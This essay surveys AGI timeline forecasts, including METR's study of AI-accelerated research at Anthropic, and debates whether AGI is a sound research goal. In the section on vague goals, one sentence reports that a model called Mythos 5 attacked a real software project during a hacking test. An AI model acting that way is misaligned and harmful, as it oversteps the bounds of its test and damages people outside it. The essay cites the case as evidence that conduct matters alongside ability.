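The usual argument for short timelines is that AI has improved steadily for years. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that the time horizon had historically doubled every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that progress might be even faster, with horizons of eight hours possible by August 2025, but that did not happen.

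A newer argument is that AI now helps to build its successors. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively credited AI with around 80% of the acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

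The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast much earlier dates because of the report. They calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This fits METR's figures, since 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

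Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. They mainly concluded that the model was wrong. But the measurement was rough, so such a sharp disagreement is also a reason to doubt the measurement.

Karthik Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that some of the acceleration may come from giving researchers more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computers.

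Tadepalli also doubts the reported gains in productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which by the same calculation implies a gain of only about 1.3 times.

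His most important objection for AGI is that faster AI research may not produce an AI that can do everything else. Machine learning experiments give quick, clear results, but a system that excels at running them might still lack the data to learn how to manage a hospital or calm an angry customer. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher to solve such problems soon after it is developed. METR's report is about research at one AI company, so it contains no evidence either way.

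### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Researchers and forecasters who expect AGI later most often cite poor reliability, the difficulty of physical work and slow adoption, each of which matters for only some definitions of AGI.

Reliability matters for nearly all of them. The institute's definition requires success on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk job, but the tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time are still much shorter than those they complete 50% of the time. The median forecast for when an AI would succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks was 2030 among the panel's experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The panel had just underestimated progress on the same measure, so these dates may also be too late.

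All three forecasts in the first table cover only mental or non-physical tasks, whereas Simon's prediction and the automation of every occupation also require machines to do physical work. A forecaster could therefore consistently expect minimal AGI next year and robots that can do a plumber's job in 2060.

Slow adoption delays AGI's effects on the world more than it delays AGI itself. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* describes a March 2026 survey of economists. Even in a scenario of rapid AI progress, their median forecast was that the share of Americans in the labour force would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050. That is a large change, but far from the end of work. Because the scenario assumed rapid progress, the forecast does not imply that AI will remain weak.

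Another approach is to forecast separately each ability that AI still lacks, such as continual learning, long-range planning and creative ideas. A contributor to the discussion of *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* suggests this and expects it to produce later dates. That is plausible if the problems are unrelated, because five abilities that each have an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 would have only a 33% chance of all arriving by then. But one advance, or a good enough AI researcher, might solve several problems together, which would bring the chance much closer to 80%.

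Voss reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 researchers in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They pointed to diminishing returns from hardware and a shortage of good training data.

It is hard to say whether they were right, because "current approaches" is not clearly defined. Besides training bigger networks on more text, companies have rewarded models for correct answers, let them reason for longer and given them software for working as agents. Todd argued in March 2025 that all four methods would keep improving models through 2028, and found in October 2026 that so far they had. Predictions that progress would stall have been wrong up to now, but someone who thought that AGI needed more than size could point out that much of the progress came from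 the three methods other than training bigger networks.

### What company leaders stand to gain

Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all benefit when investors and recruits believe AGI is near. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. These interests are a reason to look for other evidence before relying on the three men's dates, but they don't make the dates wrong, and all three have seen models that outsiders have not.

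As a rough correction, Todd suggests that things company leaders expected in six months have tended to take six to 18 months. The same ratio would turn Hassabis's two to three years into a range of 2028 to 2035. Nobody knows whether a rule drawn from short forecasts works for long ones. A better check is to ask people who do not sell AI. Sentinel's middle date is 2031, and Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. These people may have other motives. Lifland and colleagues, for example, want companies to pause, and an alarming date helps their case.

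Amodei made his best-known forecast in January 2025. According to Kanchwala, he predicted that AI would outperform nearly everyone at nearly every task in two or three years, which means between January 2027 and January 2028.

### The 1911 test

Hassabis has proposed a test for the kind of AGI he is forecasting. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could work out general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911 physicists had special relativity and the mathematics of curved spaces, and they knew of an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, but they lacked the theory that connected them.

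Accounts of the test differ. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a version in which the system's knowledge stops at 1901 and it must make the discoveries Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and an explanation of the photoelectric effect. This version would be harder to pass by luck because it requires several breakthroughs in different parts of physics.

Passing the test would be strong evidence of originality, which Ben Goertzel and others find missing in current models. If no later text had slipped into its training data, the system could not have read the answer. Passing would be much weaker evidence of the full range of human abilities in Hassabis's own definition, since a machine that rediscovered general relativity might still be very bad at other tasks, such as running a meeting.

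Failing the test would not prove much either. Almost no human could pass it, and far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models are normally trained on, so a system might fail because it had too little to learn from. François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, could reasonably object that a lack of text doesn't excuse the failure, since Einstein had read only a tiny part of what survives.

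The examiners would also know the answer, so they could easily help the system by accident. Asking it whether gravity might be related to geometry would give away the central idea. If it produced a thousand theories and a physicist picked out the right one, the physicist would have done some of the work. To pass convincingly, the system would have to recognise the right theory itself, perhaps as Einstein did in November 1915, by calculating the drift in Mercury's orbit and finding that the result matched observations.

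## Is AGI a sound goal for research?

Hassabis's 1911 test, like any forecast of AGI, rests on the assumption that AGI is worth building. Teun van der Weij reports on the forum LessWrong that in the 2025 survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 77% gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. The 77% do not all oppose building AGI, since a company could try to build it and hold back anything too risky. Respondents could also skip topics, and only 31% answered the questions about robots and other physical AI (AAAI, 2025), so the 77% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

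Critics of AGI as a goal tend to combine three claims: the concept is vague, pursuing it does harm, and the promises attached to it are false. Each needs its own evidence. The $100 billion profit threshold in OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft was a definite number, yet critics like it even less than the vaguer definitions. Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would soon do any human work was false, but AI research of that period was not worthless. A machine can also be dangerous whether or not anyone can say that it is an AGI. In Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), Yoshua Bengio doubts that AGI will be the next big breakthrough but warns that AI may already have dangerous capabilities.

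### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make the fullest case against the goal. They describe six traps that they think affect AI research in general and that talk of AGI makes worse:

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals and don't notice that they disagree | News reports repeat claims about AGI without asking what the speaker means by it |
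| Supercharging bad science | Vague terms make claims hard to test | Researchers said a model showed "imagination" because it could link objects to their wider visual context |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a choice of values as a technical matter | Legg and Hutter's formula ranks agents without asking which abilities are worth having |
| Goal lottery | Luck or money decides which goals people adopt | Researchers chase top benchmark scores because the scores bring prestige and funding |
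| Generality debt | Developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for | Most papers that depend on the idea of generality never define it |
| Normalised exclusion | The people a system affects have no say in its goals | Image-recognition software mistook Black people for gorillas, and the fault persisted for more than eight years |

The name "generality debt" comes from "technical debt", a programmer's term for shortcuts that create more work later. A hospital that buys a general-purpose assistant, for instance, still has to decide which tasks to trust it with. If the assistant is bad at reading prescriptions, finding out after installation leaves the hospital with more to fix than asking beforehand would.

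The first trap is the easiest to confirm, since Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang both announced the arrival of AGI without saying what they meant. The evidence that pursuing AGI makes the other five worse is weaker. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not compare research aimed at AGI with other AI research, and some of their best examples come from narrow AI, such as the image-recognition software. Their historical example of a goal lottery is the long neglect of neural networks while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which were programs of handwritten rules for a single field. That happened after most AI researchers had given up on general intelligence. Researchers who abandoned AGI could therefore still fall into these traps.

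Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend stating research goals much more specifically, pursuing many goals by different methods, and letting more people help choose them. They would also share computing power more evenly, since most of it might otherwise go to AGI.

They take seriously the reply that better definitions would be enough, and they credit *Levels of AGI* with avoiding the first trap by discussing the disagreements openly. But people often want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think so many people now expect so much from the words "general" and "intelligence" that no careful definition can control the hype.

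If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is vaguer than AGI and doesn't meet their own first recommendation. They defend it by saying that researchers already know how to check whether a product meets the needs of particular patients or customers. That is true, but somebody has to name the patients and the need first, which replaces the original goal with a much more specific one.

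### Patterns that look like understanding

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues discuss the second trap, bad science, in *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024). They extracted a rough world map from an untrained network and also ran two experiments with economic data.

One study applied principal component analysis, a standard method for condensing many related numbers into a few, to daily interest rates on US government bonds of different lengths. The first number it produced closely followed the overall level of rates. The second followed the gap between long-term and short-term rates, which economists use to judge where the economy is heading. The method found these quantities without understanding economics, because it picks out whatever accounts for most of the variation in the data, and in bond markets that happens to be something economists care about.

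The other experiment used a fairly small language model that other researchers had trained to sort sentences from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, by whether they favoured higher interest rates, lower ones or neither. Altmeyer and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict inflation from the model's internal activity. It did about as well as a basic forecast from past inflation. An enthusiast might have claimed from this result that the model had learned how the economy works.

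The researchers then made up sentences about birds, including one saying that the number of doves must return to target to avoid "dovelation". The probe predicted higher inflation when the sentences described a growing number of birds and lower inflation when the number was falling. There should have been no such effect for birds, but it was only somewhat weaker than for sentences about prices.

This clearly shows that a successful probe is poor evidence of understanding, but it is weaker evidence that the model failed to understand. The probe was trained only on central-bank sentences, so its training never required it to distinguish prices from birds. It may have detected a general signal for "rising" while the model represented the difference between prices and birds somewhere the probe didn't use.

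The experiments also do not address evidence from behaviour, such as Astra's success at unfamiliar games. Altmeyer and colleagues say that anyone who claims signs of AGI has to rule out the more mundane explanation that an algorithm merely combined what was in its training data. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that explanation much harder to accept, although the proof is weak evidence of generality.

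### How uncertainty attracts money

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains why such a vague idea has attracted so much investment. Ordinary hype promises a product soon, and people are disappointed if it fails. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some unknown date, so nobody can check the promise now and the excitement can last for decades. A company that promises AGI can change the definition, the use or the date, whereas one that promises better insulin fails visibly if the insulin doesn't work.

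Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine uncertainties that help sustain the promise of AGI. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what it would be for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. People fill these gaps with what he calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined futures that sound like facts because engineers and scientists describe them.

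These stories suit venture capitalists, who expect most of their investments to fail and need a few enormous successes. In April 2025, investors agreed to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI, then the largest private funding round for a technology start-up. The stories also give company leaders influence over policy, because the people who promise abundance are often the ones who warn governments about the dangers. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave such a warning before the US Senate in May 2023. Another of his ventures, Worldcoin, sells an identity and payment system as a remedy for problems of widespread AI that OpenAI is helping to create.

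The account of AGI claims as hype is plausible, but it is hard to see what would count against it, because it treats both hopes and fears as hype and says that predicting AGI soon creates urgency while predicting it later avoids accountability. Its evidence is public statements, which can't show how much of the $40 billion was for AGI and how much was for ChatGPT's expected profits. AAAI's panel reasonably wonders whether companies gain from saying that their product might end humanity. Some of the promises can also be checked. Shane Legg, for example, has given roughly the same date for AGI, 2028, since 2011.

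Belsunces Gonçalves goes further and treats AGI as technically infeasible, although the researchers he cites disagree about that. Explaining why people believe in the promise of AGI cannot establish whether AGI is feasible.

There is better historical evidence that overpromising does harm. AAAI attributes several "AI winters", periods when interest and funding collapsed, to promises the field could not keep. Even machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" for years afterwards. But exaggeration does not require a general goal. The expert systems of the 1980s were narrow, and their failure to meet expectations helped bring on one of those winters.

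### Who benefits?

*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that the term helps technology companies take private and public money without accountability. The companies get the money now on the promise that everyone will benefit at some point. Investors announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres, at a White House event in January 2025, where SoftBank's Masayoshi Son said that AGI was coming "very, very soon".

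One of Hanna and Bender's examples is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said that people should not worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change. He was using a benefit that may never arrive to dismiss emissions that already exist. They also say that such promises helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. The Senate removed the ban that July, so in this case the promises influenced policy less than Hanna and Bender feared.

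Hanna and Bender's question about who benefits still applies if AGI is possible. If a company built a machine that could do most paid work, its owners would stand to gain far more than they do from today's chatbots, and everyone else would have more reason to ask for a share. Altman has suggested "universal basic compute", in which each person would own a share of the machine's computing time. Hanna and Bender find this absurd as a substitute for an income. Their objection should matter more to people who think AGI is close than to those who think it is a myth.

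### Should AI specialise instead?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, want machines that surpass people but think generality is the wrong aim. They argue that people are not general either, just good at what evolution required of them. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write.

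Demis Hassabis had already replied on X that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these. They are right, but an employer who wants a machine to do human jobs has no reason to care about tasks that no human can learn.

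They argue mathematically that no system could be good at everything computable. Their argument uses the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats any other when results are averaged over all possible problems. But the theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, and the vast majority have no pattern to learn, unlike the problems people care about. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments more weight, so the theorem does not rule out a high score on it.

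They also argue that a system with limited resources will do worse at each task the more tasks it has to learn. This happens when tasks compete, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how much a specialist can achieve. But other tasks help one another, so a model that learns to write clearly gets better at letters, reports and instructions. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a general system might match a specialist if it had specialised parts. This exception makes their claim very hard to refute, because they could credit any successful general system with hidden specialists.

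### What a vague goal can do

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare intelligence with health because both words carry judgements about what is desirable. The comparison also helps defenders of AGI, because medicine has made enormous progress without an agreed definition of health. Biology has too, although biologists still argue about whether viruses are alive. But both fields progressed by working on specific problems rather than towards a single milestone such as achieving health. A trial of a heart drug, for example, counts heart attacks and deaths.

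AGI could work in the same way, as the name of a field. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recommends this, calling AGI "a contested research space" and not a milestone that the "winning" company can declare. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues for groups of specialised systems that work together, but still uses AGI as a reference point for how much they should be able to do. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) calls the direct pursuit of AGI premature because the abilities it would depend on are not ready, and describes this position as "anti-shortcut" rather than anti-AGI.

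DeepMind's researchers agree with the critics that vagueness is harmful. Burnell and colleagues say it leads people to underestimate some systems and overestimate others, and makes good rules harder to write. They want to solve this with shared measurements. Morris and colleagues had the same aim for *Levels of AGI*, which they modelled partly on the standard levels of automation for cars. Those levels let regulators require a driver's attention in some kinds of car but not others.

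This is a strong argument for measurement but a weaker one for AGI as a research goal. A regulator could use separate scores for memory, planning and persuasion without deciding whether a system was an AGI. Burnell and colleagues also point out that people need to know what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. When Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a hacking test, the problem was its conduct, which an ability score would not have revealed.

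The best evidence for AGI as a research goal is what general systems have achieved. Researchers have built specialised theorem-proving programs since the 1950s, and none of them proved the Riemann hypothesis. Claude, a general system that also writes computer code and answers letters, found a proof with guidance from a mathematician and the use of a specialised proof checker.

It is less clear how much credit the goal deserves. Google researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, while trying to improve machine translation, a narrow task. Companies that wanted AGI then had a reason to make transformers much larger and train them on a much wider range of data. The goal may have mattered most in persuading people to spend so much on an idea developed for a narrower purpose.

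### What each side has to concede after 2026

Hanna and Bender included "doing science autonomously" among the things people wrongly expect from a program good at predicting words. Claude did not produce its proof autonomously, but the proof was a far larger contribution to mathematics than their description of chatbots would suggest. Belsunces Gonçalves wrote that AGI had no clear path to profit, but selling AI before reaching AGI has since proved lucrative for OpenAI and Anthropic.

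Goldfeder and colleagues repeat LeCun's argument that a language model's errors grow exponentially with the length of its output. The argument assumes nothing catches errors along the way, but Lean caught them in Claude's very long proof. It may still hold for long tasks that no program can check.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have less to retract, because they never said AGI was impossible. They do have to account for how well concentrating on one approach has worked so far, though it could still prove to be a mistake, as it did with expert systems.

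Defenders of AGI as a research goal concede problems with the goal itself. The most impressive results of 2026 had exact targets, such as the Riemann hypothesis and the ARC games. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend specific goals of this kind, although general systems reached them. On the freelance projects, where the target was looser, the best agent still failed most of the time. Vagueness has also become a bigger problem as the systems have improved, because company leaders can now credibly claim that AGI is here without naming a test.

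It is too early to judge the largest promises about AI. Hassabis, for example, has suggested that AI could end all disease within five to ten years. A proof about prime numbers does not show that it will.

### What a good target needs

*AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2025 by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. A bomb's explosion was unmistakable, and its use had immediate effects. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI. Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, and people decide how much power to give a machine, whatever it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that a company's declaration of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act.

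That prediction held up reasonably well in September 2026, which was a fair test of it. Brockman's remarks produced headlines and arguments, but by then no contract depended on them. Highly capable AI could still have sudden effects. A new ability to break into computers, for example, could matter within days, whatever anyone called the system.

Most research goals are less clear than building a bomb, but they should still have a stated test, a result that would count as failure, and some connection to what people care about. The last requirement is easy to overlook. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) points out that the longest-surviving lineages on Earth lack general intelligence, and that the one species known for it has created new threats to its own existence. Survival is only one thing worth wanting, but the argument is a reminder that someone has to say what general intelligence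 would be for.

| Target | Stated test? | Could it clearly fail? | Do people care about the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, with no definition | No | No | Yes, but each person imagines a different result |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | No agreed list of work | Only in obvious cases | Yes, since it concerns their jobs |
| All ten abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Yes, though examiners may choose different questions | Yes, as GPT-5 did | Partly; the score does not predict how useful a system is |
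| Learning unfamiliar games efficiently (ARC-AGI-3) | Yes | Yes, as nearly every system did in March 2026 | Indirectly |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Learning speed, on useful tasks that nobody has listed | Not until somebody lists them | Yes, by definition |
| Benefiting human beings (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins (AlphaFold) | Yes, against shapes measured in laboratories | Yes | Yes, mainly through biology and medicine |

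AGI is a poor single target for research unless someone defines it, and the definitions that are easiest to test are further from what most people want. Its critics' alternatives have much the same problem when they are equally broad. Only the narrow goal does well in every column, which supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' preference for many specific goals. A general system could pursue all of those goals, so the preference is not an argument against building one.

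A deadline would make failure harder to explain away. Marcus and Brundage's bet has a deadline, named tasks and judges. OpenAI's plan for an autonomous AI researcher has a date but no agreed test.
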